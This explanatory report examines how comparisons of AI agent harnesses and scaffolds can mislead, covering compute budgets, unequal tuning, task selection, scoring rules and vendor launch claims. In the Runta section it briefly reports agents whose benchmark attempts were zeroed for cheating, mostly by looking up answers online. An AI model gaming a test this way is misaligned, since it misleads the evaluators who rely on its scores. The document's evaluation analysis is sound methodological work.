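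A low step limit may have widened the gap that Zhang and colleagues found. They stopped every agent after 50 steps, while Liu and Han allowed 300. In the logs, the minimal harness often used up its steps before finishing a promising fix. Higher spending doesn't fully explain the better harnesses' gains, though. With GPT-5.4, the full harness cost less than the minimal one (\$23.05 versus \$34.19) because it compressed the conversation. With GLM-5.1, the full harness cost 71% more.

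Reruns help separate both effects from noise, but the scores in Zhang and colleagues' repeated runs are surprisingly close. If 13% of tasks flipped between pass and fail from one run to the next, two runs of 100 tasks would differ by about 3 points on average. None of the nine pairs of runs in their grid differed by more than one point. They don't explain this stability, and a few more runs would show whether it lasts. Their harness gaps are larger than ordinary rerun noise, but some of their ranking reversals are not. For example, Kimi leads GPT-5.4 by only half a point in the improved harness.

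Shi and colleagues ran Claude models in Claude Code and GPT models in Codex, but never the other way round. Their regression gives each harness one fixed effect, so it can't detect whether a harness helps one model and hurts another, the kind of effect Liu and Han found. Also, many of their 54 benchmarks test question answering and other work that makes less use of a coding harness.

To detect whether a model works especially well with a particular harness, researchers need to run every model in every harness more than once. *MedicalHarness* (2026), which compares harnesses on medical tasks, divides the variation in scores into four parts: the model, the harness, their interaction, and the difference between repeated runs. Without the last part, researchers can mistake random variation between runs for a special fit between a model and a harness.

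## How much tuning did each side get?

Some of the largest gaps between harnesses came from small, fixable problems, such as a shell with no time limit or a cut-off response that the harness didn't ask the model to continue. A developer who spent an afternoon on the losing combination might have fixed them. Tuning includes fixing such problems so that the system runs properly on a benchmark, as well as trying prompts and adjusting settings such as the temperature or the number of agents. People who build a scaffold have to tune it to make it work at all, but they can easily run the baseline just once, with its default settings.

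Unequal tuning is harder to detect than unequal token use. The provider's bill records the tokens used in the final experiment, but tuning happens before that and nobody measures it. A paper can report only correct numbers and still leave out every prompt its developers tried and dropped.

Tuning can produce a false gain in two ways. It may find settings that really improve the scaffold, but the baseline might have improved as much with the same effort. Developers may also try many versions and keep the one with the highest score, but the part of its gain that came from luck disappears on new tasks.

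### An old problem in machine learning

Researchers met this problem long before agents. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) used a large automatic search to retune several language model designs. Well-tuned LSTMs, a design from the 1990s, then beat newer designs that had seemed to improve on them. In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) studied generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce images by trying to fool a second network. They found that most variants reached similar scores given enough tuning and random restarts.

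*Show Your Work* (Dodge et al., 2019) proposes that researchers report the best score they would expect for each number of tuning trials, not just the best score they found, so that readers can see the tuning effort behind a result.

Suppose developers try $N$ settings and sort the scores from lowest to highest, $v_1 \le \dots \le v_N$. To estimate the best of $n$ trials, treat each trial as a random draw from those scores. All $n$ draws fall among the lowest $i$ scores with probability $(i/N)^n$. The best draw is therefore the $i$-th score with probability $(i/N)^n - ((i-1)/N)^n$, and the expected best score is

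$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\left[\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^n\right].$$

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this estimate is biased downward. The formula allows the same trial to be drawn twice, and the repeat can't raise the best score. An unbiased estimate averages the best score over every set of $n$ different trials, which gives $v_i$ a weight of $\binom{i-1}{n-1}/\binom{N}{n}$. The pass@k formula makes the same correction for scores that are only right or wrong.

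If five settings score 60, 62, 63, 65 and 70, the two estimates are:

| Trials | Dodge and colleagues' formula | Unbiased estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.0 | 64.0 |
| 2 | 65.8 | 66.3 |
| 3 | 66.9 | 67.8 |
| 5 | 68.2 | 70.0 |

Suppose two teams test identical copies of this system. If one tries all five settings and keeps the best, while the other tries one at random, the first team will lead by 6 points on average.

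The curve covers only trials that somebody recorded. It also treats them as random draws, but a person tuning by hand learns from each failure and usually improves faster.

### Debate depends on its settings

*Should we be going MAD?* (Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2023) compared debate with other methods using GPT-3.5. In one debate system, Multi-Persona, an "angel" answers the question, a "devil" argues against it and a judge decides. With its original prompts, Multi-Persona did worse than any other method on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. When Smit and colleagues told the agents to agree with each other 90% of the time, it went from last to first, ahead of the vote over independent answers. The same instruction also worked with GPT-4 but not with Mixtral, an open model. On a set of trick arithmetic questions, encouraging disagreement worked better.

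The reversal is weaker evidence for debate than it seems. Smit and colleagues chose the 90% setting using 376 questions from MedQA itself, and they didn't run a similar new search for the vote. At that setting, the devil agrees nine times out of ten, so the agents mostly stop debating. With the original prompts, Multi-Persona's final answers were less accurate than its first agent's opening answers, so the new instruction may mainly have stopped the debate from lowering accuracy.

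They conclude that debate is more sensitive to its settings than other methods. But across their datasets, the most variation came from single agents, votes and a method that refines sampled answers. On a chess task, a single agent scored 27% with its best settings and 18% with its median ones, so a careless choice of settings could have lowered the baseline's score by a third.

A fairer test in the same study used settings chosen for each method on other datasets of the same type. The vote was one of the two best methods on medical questions. On non-medical questions, single agents beat every method except the vote and Multi-Persona. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that debate beat the sampled baseline in only 21% of the comparisons from this study.

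*Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* varied the number of agents and rounds and found that poor settings don't explain all of debate's losses to a single agent. It left Multi-Persona out of the test of rounds because that system can stop early, so its result doesn't contradict Smit and colleagues. Debate may well be undertuned in general. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a review of 141 studies, finds that most use a narrow set of designs out of convention rather than because anyone compared the alternatives.

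### One worked example in the prompt

Giving both sides the same prompt doesn't settle the matter either. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Bounds of LLM Reasoning*, ran GPT-3.5 alone and in debates, with and without a worked example in the prompt. These are the averages over three question sets:

| System | No worked example | With a worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 67.4% | 75.6% |
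| Debate, three agents | 71.7% | 73.9% |

Debate leads by 4.3 points when neither side gets the example and trails by 1.8 points when both do. Giving the example only to the debaters would produce a lead of 6.5 points. A weak shared prompt can therefore favour the scaffold, because discussion makes up for some of what the prompt lacks.

The question sets are too small to rank the two systems. Two of them have only 100 questions each. Without the example, nearly all of debate's lead comes from four questions on one of these sets and nine on the other. With the example, the single agent leads by two questions on each of the three sets, so "nearly the same" is a fair description of that result.

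### Connecting an agent to a benchmark

How an agent is connected to a benchmark can matter more than any prompt. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, on 350 bug-fixing tasks. The benchmark accepts only a patch, a text file that lists code changes in a strict format. OpenClaw doesn't normally produce one, so it needs an adapter, a program that connects it to the benchmark.

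OpenClaw, running GLM 5.1, solved 19.1% of the tasks with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. A later version of the study, which averages three runs, gives 19.3% and 71.2%. The minimal adapter asked the model to type the patch into its final answer, where a wrong line number or a missing line break could make it unusable. The full adapter let the agent edit the files and then generated the patch from the changes. It also prepared the workspace and gave fuller instructions, so the comparison doesn't show how much each part contributed.

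Zheng and colleagues built the minimal adapter as a diagnostic and did not propose 19% as OpenClaw's real score. But a researcher who used OpenClaw as a baseline and stopped at the first adapter that ran would have published a similar score. Liu and Han cite the result as a reason to distrust score gaps between harnesses, since part of any gap may reflect how well someone connected each harness.

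Integration faults are easier to find than other kinds of undertuning. A researcher can count the attempts that ended with an unreadable answer, an unusable patch or a call to a tool that doesn't exist. If one side has many more of these failures, its score is a poor measure of its design.

A good adapter doesn't equalise the tuning inside each harness. Zheng and colleagues' later comparison includes Meta-Harness, which automatically improved an existing harness using feedback from the same tasks that were used for the final score. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the harness's score rose from 71.5% to 74.9%. They warn that this isn't a fair comparison with the other harnesses, although the best of those still scored higher, at 81.7%.

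### When software does the tuning

If software does the tuning, researchers can count its trials and cost. In code evolution, a language model writes programs, the system scores them, and the model writes new versions based on earlier ones. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared such systems with two much simpler methods:

- Random sampling asks the model for many programs independently and keeps the best.
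- Sequential sampling generates a batch of programs, then shows the model a few random ones that ran successfully and asks for another batch. It doesn't favour the ones that scored well.

The original study covered mathematical problems, machine-learning competitions and the design of agent scaffolds. A later version adds optimisation problems. The table leaves out scaffold design, and its last two columns count the tasks on which each baseline matched or beat the more elaborate system:

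| Tasks | Limit for each method | Rival | Random sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 mathematical problems | \$20 per problem | ShinkaEvolve | 4 | 6 |
| 10 machine-learning competitions | 24 hours each, one graphics chip | AIDE | 2 | 6 |
| 10 optimisation problems | 50 programs per problem | ShinkaEvolve | 8 | 8 |

"Competitive" accurately describes these results. On the mathematical problems, sequential sampling had an average rank of 1.83 and ShinkaEvolve had 1.89, with a single ShinkaEvolve run per problem. Random sampling did clearly worse than AIDE. Using two simple baselines also gives two chances for one of them to match the scaffold being compared.

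Gideoni and colleagues took unusual care in tuning the rival system, ShinkaEvolve. It wasn't competitive at its default settings, so they adjusted it, mainly by limiting the model's reasoning on each program. They also tested whether a prompt made for one system suits another. ShinkaEvolve comes with an expert prompt for packing 26 circles into a square, where a higher total radius is better. Replacing it with a minimal prompt raised random sampling's score from 2.626 to 2.632 and sequential sampling's from 2.621 to 2.636. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the expert prompt to prevent errors that their system tends to make.

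People did the most valuable tuning. On one of the mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's code-evolution system, had lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions, and all three methods then reached 0.3482. Crediting that gain to a search method would have been badly wrong, and counting tokens or trials would not have revealed the mistake.

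### Picking the luckiest scaffold

In the scaffold experiment, each method designed sequences of up to ten model calls to answer questions from AIME, a math contest. ADAS, one of the automatic designers that lost to a five-answer vote in the study by Jwalapuram and colleagues, could evaluate up to 90 scaffolds. ShinkaEvolve evaluated about 60, and random sampling evaluated 50. Each scaffold answered the 30 questions from 2024 three times, and the best one then answered the 2025 questions.

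The chosen scaffolds scored more than 10 points lower on the 2025 questions. Simple votes also scored lower, probably because the 2025 contest was harder, but only by about 5 points. All the searched scaffolds did worse than a simple vote.

Luck in the selection can explain much of the extra fall. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that getting the standard deviation of a score down to half a point would take more than 60 answers per question. Noise shrinks with the square root of the number of repetitions, so with three answers per question it is at least

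$$0.5 \times \sqrt{60/3} \approx 2.2 \text{ points}.$$

The highest of 50 random draws from a normal distribution lies about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. If all 50 scaffolds were equally good, the winner would look about 5 points better than it was. Real scaffolds differ in quality, so this estimate is rough, but it is close to the gap between the two falls.

Testing every scaffold 60 times would multiply the cost by more than 20. Gideoni and colleagues recommend a cascade, which gives every scaffold a small test and then a larger one to only the most promising, such as the top fifth. They estimate that this costs half as much as giving every scaffold the larger test. They also compare whole distributions of scores, because one lucky run can inflate an average. With both changes, random sampling found a scaffold that did about as well on the 2025 questions as the simple baseline,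 a vote over ten answers.

### Models that grew up in one harness

Training can tune a model to a harness. Developers of open coding models often fine-tune them on transcripts of successful agent runs, and most of the public transcripts come from one harness, OpenHands. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, ran four fine-tuned models in other harnesses and compared them with the models they started from. The scores are percentages of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved:

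| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, before fine-tuning | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
| SERA | 54.2 | 33.4 | 35.8 | 26.4 |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5 | 50.8 | 26.2 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, before fine-tuning | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| Nebius | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |

SWE-Lego and Nebius were fine-tuned on OpenHands transcripts. Nebius lost 29 points in mini-SWE-agent, and SWE-Lego lost 44 in OpenCode, mostly because OpenCode couldn't parse its tool calls. Nex-N1 was fine-tuned on transcripts in several formats and still lost 35 points in mini-SWE-agent, so mixing formats doesn't reliably prevent these losses. The scores of the two models without this fine-tuning varied by 21 and 14 points across harnesses, less than those of any fine-tuned model.

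Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning causes the divergence. The table supports this for Nebius, which gained 24.5 points over its starting model in OpenHands but only 6.4 in mini-SWE-agent. SWE-Lego is a counterexample, since it gained 23.6 points in OpenHands and 29.6 in mini-SWE-agent. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B also lost nearly three-quarters of its score between those two harnesses, a larger share than any of its three fine-tuned versions did. A model that starts near 50% can lose more points than a lower-scoring model while losing a smaller share of its score.

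The comparison may also contain unequal tuning. Thangarajah and colleagues used previously reported OpenHands scores for the fine-tuned models and the untrained Qwen3-30B-A3B, but produced the rest of the table themselves. SERA and Nex-N1 failed completely in Claude Code until the researchers worked around a conflict over context length.

Whether it is fair to test a model in the harness it was trained in depends on the claim. Someone choosing a coding agent will use the model and harness together, so it is fair to test them together. But if a vendor says that its harness is better designed, a model trained in that harness gives it an advantage unrelated to the design. The vendor would need to show that the harness also helps models that weren't trained in it.

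The advantage may be small for leading commercial models. In Liu and Han's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hard tasks in Anthropic's own Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 21 in DeepSeek's own harness and between 19 and 23 in the other three.

Training can also build a scaffold's benefits into the baseline model. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) describes Harness-Zero, a method that trains a model to reproduce the benefits of an optimised harness and then removes the harness. If such a model matches a scaffolded one, the harness may still have been useful, because the plain model has already learned to reproduce its benefits.

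### Ways to equalise the effort

Giving both sides the same number of trials is the simplest remedy, and it works well with a curve of expected best scores. But ten trials may cover everything worth trying in a vote, which has few settings, and very little of what could be tried in a system with a dozen settings. Trials also differ in cost. When Gideoni and colleagues counted programs instead of dollars, their baselines looked slightly worse against ShinkaEvolve, which spent less on each program.

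Matching search tokens or dollars corrects for this but leaves out the work that went into the default settings before the count began. Matching running time favours methods that can run in parallel. On the mathematical problems, the baselines took one to three hours each and ShinkaEvolve about ten. Matching hours of human effort would come closer to what matters, but outsiders can't check those hours, and the scaffold's inventor achieves more in an hour than someone new to the baseline.

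A shared prompt optimiser, a program that searches for good prompts automatically, removes much of that human advantage. It should produce a separate prompt for each system, because the circle-packing results show that a prompt written for one method can worsen another's performance. The optimiser needs enough development questions, or it will pick prompts that scored well by chance, as the scaffold searches did with scaffolds.

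The most convincing baseline would be tuned by people who want it to win. This is slow to organise and requires willing opponents, so it suits a few important claims better than routine papers. For most comparisons, a reasonable minimum is to give each side the same amount of tuning, on development tasks separate from the final test, and to fix obvious integration faults on both sides before that test.

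## Who chose the tasks, the opponent and the settings?

Even with equal budgets and tuning, whoever runs a comparison chooses the tasks, the competing scaffold and the settings on each side. A developer can make all these choices honestly and still publish a gain that most users would never see.

### The best of ten task families

Suppose that a scaffold makes no difference on average. It helps with some kinds of task and does harm with others, so its true effect varies across task families with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The developer tests ten families and advertises the best one. If the effects follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the largest of $m$ effects is on average

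$$\sigma\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\; m\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{m-1}\,dx.$$

Here $\varphi(x)$ is the density of the standard normal distribution at $x$, and $\Phi(x)$ is the share of the distribution below $x$. One family has the value $x$, the other $m-1$ have lower values, and any of the $m$ could be the highest. For ten families the integral is 1.54, so the best family shows a gain of 7.7 points on average. The average gain is 2.8 points with two families and 9.3 with twenty.

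When developers test a scaffold on a family of tasks that suits it, repeating the experiment would confirm the gain, because the scaffold really does help with those tasks. That doesn't mean it will help as much with other work. This problem is harder to detect than picking the luckiest of many scaffolds, where the gain shrinks when the test is rerun on new questions.

Measurement noise inflates the apparent gain further. If each family's result also has a standard error of 5 points, the best of ten families looks 10.9 points better on average. About half of that gain would remain on fresh tasks from the same family.

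### A lead that changes sign

Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, measured a case like this. The study compared harnesses made by model vendors with deepagents, a neutral harness that works with models from several companies. Each pair of harnesses ran the same model twice on the same 80 tasks. Some tasks came from private code repositories and the rest from programming contests:

| Model and tasks | Vendor's harness | deepagents | Difference in points (95% interval) |
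|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, all 80 | 48.8% | 50.0% | −1.25 (−10.0 to 7.5) |
| Claude Opus 4.8, 61 repository tasks | 37.7% | 46.7% | −9.0 (−17.2 to −0.8) |
| Claude Opus 4.8, 19 contest tasks | 84.2% | 60.5% | +23.7 (2.6 to 44.7) |
| GPT-5.5, all 80 | 55.6% | 54.4% | +1.25 (−4.4 to 6.9) |
| GPT-5.5, 61 repository tasks | 41.8% | 40.2% | +1.6 (−5.7 to 9.0) |
| GPT-5.5, 19 contest tasks | 100% | 100% | 0 |

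With Claude, the overall result depends on the mix of tasks. If a share $w$ of them comes from contests, the vendor's harness leads by $-9.0 + 32.7w$ points. It would trail by 9 points with no contest tasks, tie at 28% and lead by 7 points at 50%. The average came out near zero because 24% of Arjmandi's tasks were contest problems.

Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results. The original plan predicted that any advantage would depend on the type of task but didn't specify how to divide the tasks. To test the split, Arjmandi shuffled the "repository" and "contest" labels at random and found a gap this large in only 0.3% of shuffles. That figure would be convincing if the split had been named in advance, but because it was chosen afterwards, the test has to account for the other splits Arjmandi might have chosen.

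A rough correction is to multiply the 0.3% by seven, the number of ways to sort the four task groups (three codebases and the contests) into two sets. This gives about 2%, which is still fairly strong evidence. But tasks could also be split by difficulty or length, and Arjmandi says that the number of splits considered can't be recovered. The pattern also didn't appear with GPT-5.5, where both harnesses solved every contest task. The pattern is worth testing in a new experiment with more than 19 contest tasks.

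### How one scoring rule moves the result

The time limit in Arjmandi's study also shows how much a setting can matter. The program stopped every run after 20 minutes and graded whatever code existed at that point. With Claude, deepagents hit the limit in 32 of 160 runs, while the vendor's harness hit it once. Of those 32 deepagents runs, 11 had already produced a working fix.

The rule in a design document from June was to count runs that reached the limit as failures. Under that rule, deepagents would lose those 11 successes and fall to 43%, and the vendor's harness would lead by between 5 and 6 points instead of trailing by one. Neither difference is statistically significant. Both rules are defensible, since one measures whether the code works and the other whether the agent finishes in time. But someone who chose the rule after seeing the scores could have decided which harness scored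 higher.

The method of counting tokens was another such setting. An August version of the study reported that deepagents cost 2.6 times as much per solved task as the vendor's harness with Claude, and 1.8 times as much with GPT-5.5. But the program behind those figures counted cached tokens twice for deepagents and once for the vendors' harnesses. The corrected ratios are 1.3 to 1.6 with Claude and 1.2 with GPT-5.5. With Claude, it is uncertain even which harness cost more, because 58 runs, 33 with the vendor's harness and 25 with deepagents, left no record of their token use. The ratio would be 0.7 if all the unrecorded spending belonged to the vendor's harness and 2.3 if it all belonged to deepagents.

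### Launch claims from 2023 to 2025

When Google launched Gemini Ultra in December 2023, it compared the model with OpenAI's GPT-4 using different settings for each. In *Introducing Gemini*, Pichai and Hassabis (2023) announced a score of 90.0% on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, and called Gemini the first model to outperform human experts, who score 89.8%. On its product page, Google compared this score with 86.4% for GPT-4 and noted in a footnote that the prompting techniques differed.

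They differed a good deal. GPT-4's 86.4% came from a prompt with five worked examples. Gemini's score came from a method called uncertainty-routed chain-of-thought, in which the model writes 32 reasoned answers. If enough of them agree, the program returns the most common one. Otherwise it returns a single greedy answer. The technical report, Google's *Gemini*, and its appendix give enough figures to compare the two models under the same method:

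| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Gemini's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One greedy answer | 84.0% | 84.2% | −0.2 |
| Prompt with five worked examples | 83.7% | 86.4% | −2.7 |
| Vote over 32 answers | 85.0% | about 87.3% | about −2.3 |
| Uncertainty-routed, 32 answers | 90.0% | 87.3% | +2.7 |
| As advertised (different methods) | 90.0% | 86.4% | +3.6 |

GPT-4 led or roughly tied under three of the four methods. Gemini led, and scored above the human experts, only under the method that Google had just invented. Google tuned that method's threshold separately for each model, on questions kept apart from the test, so the method was fair to GPT-4. The technical report disclosed every figure in the table, but a reader of the product page would have learned only that Gemini was ahead.

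In 2024, Cognition's *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* reported that Devin had solved 13.86% of the tasks it attempted on SWE-bench, against a previous best of 1.96%. Devin attempted a random quarter of the benchmark, 570 tasks. Random selection doesn't favour any system, and the sampling error of about 3 points can't explain a 12-point lead. Cognition also disclosed that the best earlier model reached only 4.80% when told exactly which files to edit, help that Devin didn't get.

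The more important difference was that the earlier records belonged to models that *SWE-agent* describes as non-interactive, which couldn't search the project or run its tests. The comparison therefore showed that an agent beats a model without tools, but it provides little evidence about Devin's own design.

Other agents provided a better comparison. SWE-agent solved 12.5% of the full benchmark two months later. *AutoCodeRover* (2024) ran a different agent on Devin's own 570 tasks and solved 12.63% with one attempt per task, seven tasks fewer than Devin. It describes its result as higher than Devin's, but that is true only of the 18.77% it reports with three attempts. By late 2025, the top agents on the public leaderboard were solving more than 70% of tasks, according to *The End of Code Review* (2026).

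xAI's launch of Grok 3 in February 2025 repeated Google's mismatch in a simpler form. A chart of scores on the AIME 2025 mathematics contest gave the Grok 3 models credit for a vote over 64 answers, but showed OpenAI's o3-mini-high with a single answer. When each model gave one answer, o3-mini-high scored higher than both Grok 3 reasoning models.

Later that year, Microsoft compared its scaffold MAI-DxO with practising physicians. In MAI-DxO, a language model plays a panel of doctors who question a patient and order tests. Using OpenAI's o3, it diagnosed about 80% of a set of difficult published cases, while the physicians diagnosed 20%. But the physicians were generalists, and Microsoft barred them from using search engines or consulting colleagues, which they could do in ordinary practice.

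Plain o3 is a better baseline for judging the scaffold. It diagnosed about 79% of the cases, so nearly all of the lead over the physicians came from the model. The scaffold's main contribution was to cut the simulated cost of medical tests by about 70% compared with plain o3.

### A vendor's harness and a rival's

Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, is the vendor that made the 2.4-point claim mentioned earlier. Liu and Han cite an August 2026 post in which Zhipu advertised that lead for its ZCode harness over Claude Code, with both running its own GLM-5.3 model. Choosing that model could favour ZCode, since Zhipu says on its *ZCode* product page that GLM "is tuned for ZCode".

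A true lead of 2.4 points is also hard to detect. If the two harnesses get different outcomes on 13% of tasks, as in Liu and Han's tests, and each is run once, an 80% chance of detecting the lead requires about 1,800 tasks, but SWE-bench Verified has only 500.

Zhipu's model card for *GLM-5.3* follows better practice. According to its notes, Zhipu ran GLM-5.3 in Claude Code for eight of the 16 reported benchmarks and in mini-SWE-agent for another. The notes don't mention ZCode. Using a rival's harness makes it less likely that the scores depend on a private advantage. On ExploitGym, which tests turning software flaws into working attacks, Zhipu also ran two competing models in the same harness with the same settings.

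Some choices on the card still favour GLM-5.3. The ExploitGym time limits are two and six hours, which Zhipu adjusts for each model's writing speed. At the listed speeds of 115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 can write nearly three times as much text in the same writing time. The comparison therefore doesn't match compute, though a buyer in a hurry may want it.

On two other benchmarks, Zhipu removed some of the original checks for cheating because they rejected valid work, and had a language model inspect the solutions instead. The card gives plausible reasons for this but doesn't say whether the rivals' scores come from the same altered checks.

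The card's opening summary is more selective than its table. It names Terminal Bench 3.0 and Agents' Last Exam as benchmarks where GLM-5.3 leads other open models. The table also includes benchmarks where Kimi K3 scores higher than GLM-5.3, by 0.1 points on Terminal Bench 2.1, 0.6 on DeepSWE and 3.5 on Toolathlon Verified. The summary also reports a 50% improvement over the previous GLM on Zhipu's in-house coding benchmark, a result outsiders can't check from the card.

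At the other extreme, Arjmandi describes a benchmark that used a single invented task. The company that ran it, HarnessRouter, reported in August 2026 that its own harness was 1.5 to 2.1 times cheaper than the model vendors' harnesses. It ran each configuration five times, but only on that task, so the saving may not hold on others. It also measured cost in the application's credits instead of dollars.

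### Runta's 27,280 runs

Runta's *Introducing FrontierHarness Eval v1.1*, published in November 2026, is a much stronger company benchmark. Runta tested 22 harness configurations with five models on 62 command-line tasks, four times each. Every attempt started in a fresh environment, so no agent could find files left by an earlier one. Runta kept each harness's version and settings the same across all five models. It also audited the logs for cheating and scored 216 attempts zero, including 163 in which the agent had looked up answers online.

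Runta sells the environments the agents ran in, and its partner Baseten served the models. Both companies therefore have a reason to promote harness testing, but no obvious reason to favour a particular harness.

The main finding is that each model had a different best-value harness. OpenAI's Codex CLI was the best value with GLM-5.3, at \$0.80 per solved task, but ranked 12th with Meta's Muse and 10th with Kimi K3. A vendor free to choose the model could therefore truthfully advertise very different results. Zhipu's ZCode had the highest overall pass rate across the five models, at 61.9%, but wasn't the best value with either of the company's own models.

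Runta checked how far the winners depended on the choice of tasks. It drew 62 tasks at random from the original 62, allowing repeats, and picked the winners again, 4,000 times over:

| Model | Best-value harness | Share of draws it won |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | Codex CLI | 99.6% |
| Muse | Oh My Pi | 53% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | ZCode | 47% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Pi | 42% |
| Kimi K3 | Alma | 25% |

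Only the first result is reliable. With Kimi K3, a different but equally reasonable set of tasks would usually have produced a different winner. If all 22 harnesses were equally good, picking the top scorer five times would still give several different winners, so the variety of winners is weak evidence that each model needs its own harness. Codex CLI won clearly with one model but ranked near the middle with others, which is better evidence.

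Runta defined the "best value" harness as the one with the lowest cost per solved task, unless another harness cost at most 30% more per solved task and had a pass rate at least 5 points higher. This exception decided two of the five winners. Without it, OpenCode would have beaten ZCode with DeepSeek, and Oh My Pi would have beaten Alma with Kimi K3.

Runta's earlier version ran 12 configurations on 30 tasks each, all with Kimi K3, and Runta advertised it as neutral, with "no home-field advantage". The claim was accurate for the computing environment, which was identical for every run, but a test with one model can't show whether a harness is good in general or suits that model. In the later test, which added more models, Codex CLI was the cheapest harness per task with GLM-5.3 but only the 16th cheapest with Kimi K3.

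The choice of cost measure could also change the leader. In the earlier version, OpenCode came first by median cost of successful tasks, at \$0.06. When failures were also counted, it came fourth at \$3.24, according to a note on the dashboard.

### What vendors say in reply

Vendors can reasonably object that outsiders set up their products badly. The OpenClaw agent rose from 19% to 73% with a better adapter, so an outsider's test could greatly understate how well a product performs. Runta used default settings because it thinks they are closest to everyday use, but it also set every model to maximum reasoning effort, which may suit some harnesses better than others.

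Their second objection is that public tests may not resemble their customers' work, or may reward familiarity with the test. Google published evidence of the latter, against its own interest. On HellaSwag, a public test of everyday reasoning, Gemini Ultra scored 87.8% and GPT-4 scored 95.3%. According to *Gemini* (2023), another hundred steps of training on web pages related to HellaSwag's training questions raised Gemini Ultra's score to 96.0%. A hundred steps probably didn't make the model much better at reasoning in general.

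Both objections justify letting a vendor configure its own product, but not letting it configure the rival's product or choose the tasks alone. A sensible division is for each vendor to submit its preferred settings, within a common budget, and for someone else to pick the tasks and run the test.

### Private tasks, outside testers and early commitments

A model is less likely to have seen the answers to private tasks. Arjmandi took 179 repository tasks from unpublished code and added 77 contest problems published after the models' training data ended. Readers can't inspect the private tasks, but Arjmandi offers access under a confidentiality agreement to reviewers who check research materials, which is a reasonable compromise. The repository tasks all came from four codebases at Arjmandi's own company, so they may not be representative.

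Outside testers remove the most direct conflict of interest. Zhipu's model card includes results from three, on FrontierSWE, GDPval-AA and Toolathlon Verified. Outside testers still choose the tasks and scoring rules, so it helps if they also publish results on other sets of tasks, as Runta did when it redrew its own task set.

Fixing the tasks in advance works even when the developer runs the test. Arjmandi used a mechanical rule to cut the 256 tasks to 80. The rule kept all 24 tasks that only one of the two vendors' systems had solved in a trial run, and added 28 that both had solved and 28 that both had failed. A program then computed a hash of the list, a short code that changes if anyone alters an entry. Anyone who publishes the hash before the first scored run can later prove that the list didn't change.

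As a side effect, the rule overrepresents disputed tasks. They make up 30% of the 80 tasks but only 9% of the full set, so the averages don't describe the full set.

An early commitment also needs a public date. Arjmandi called the study's design pre-registered in the August version, but explained in the later version that the plan was in the project's own repository and had not been publicly registered. Between the plan and the experiment, the models changed, the number of runs fell from three to two, and the target number of tasks fell from 120 to 80. Arjmandi lists all these changes, but outsiders have to trust that the original dates are correct.

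The commitment should cover the task families as well as the tasks. In the example of the scaffold with no average effect, a developer who names one family before testing can expect a gain of zero, instead of the 7.7 points expected from choosing the best of ten afterwards. Publishing all ten results is even more useful, because a buyer can then look up the family closest to their own work.

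## When is an equal budget the wrong test?

A plain model with at least as much compute is the right baseline for testing whether a scaffold's design helps. But buyers and safety evaluators have other questions, which need other baselines. A comparison at a single compute budget can mislead even a researcher who cares only about design, because a scaffold's main benefit may be that it keeps improving with more compute after voting among the plain model's answers has levelled off.

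### Budgets at which the order changes

Suppose voting levels off at 70% accuracy after ten samples, while a scaffold scores 60% with the same compute and 80% with ten times as much. Voting is 10 points ahead at the smaller budget and 10 points behind at the larger one. Both comparisons are fair, but a paper that reports only one of them doesn't show that the better method depends on the budget.

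METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, found a reversal like this in 2024 with RE-Bench, a benchmark of seven machine-learning research tasks. METR gave agents and human experts the same total time per task. With two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours the experts scored twice as high as the agents.

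Agents could use eight hours as one long run, four two-hour runs or sixteen half-hour runs, with the best result counting. As with Dong and Shigida's dollars, the better split depends on how often each kind of run succeeds. If a half-hour run succeeds 10% of the time and an eight-hour run 60%, sixteen independent short runs are better, with an 81% chance of at least one success. On a harder task that no half-hour run can finish, the long run is better even if it succeeds only 5% of the time. So even when both sides get equal total time, a baseline that divides it poorly is weaker than it needs to be.

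The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since measured such curves over a much wider range. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with limits of 5 million to 100 million tokens per run. Splitting the tokens among parallel runs helped most on questions that need no tools, and least on tasks where the agent works in a persistent environment, such as a code project. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%, but that every model levelled off within the usual budget on a set of medical conversations.

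McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations of models at matched budgets over a large shared range. The same approach would work for scaffolds. It addresses the objection while keeping budgets matched, but takes far more compute than a test at one budget.

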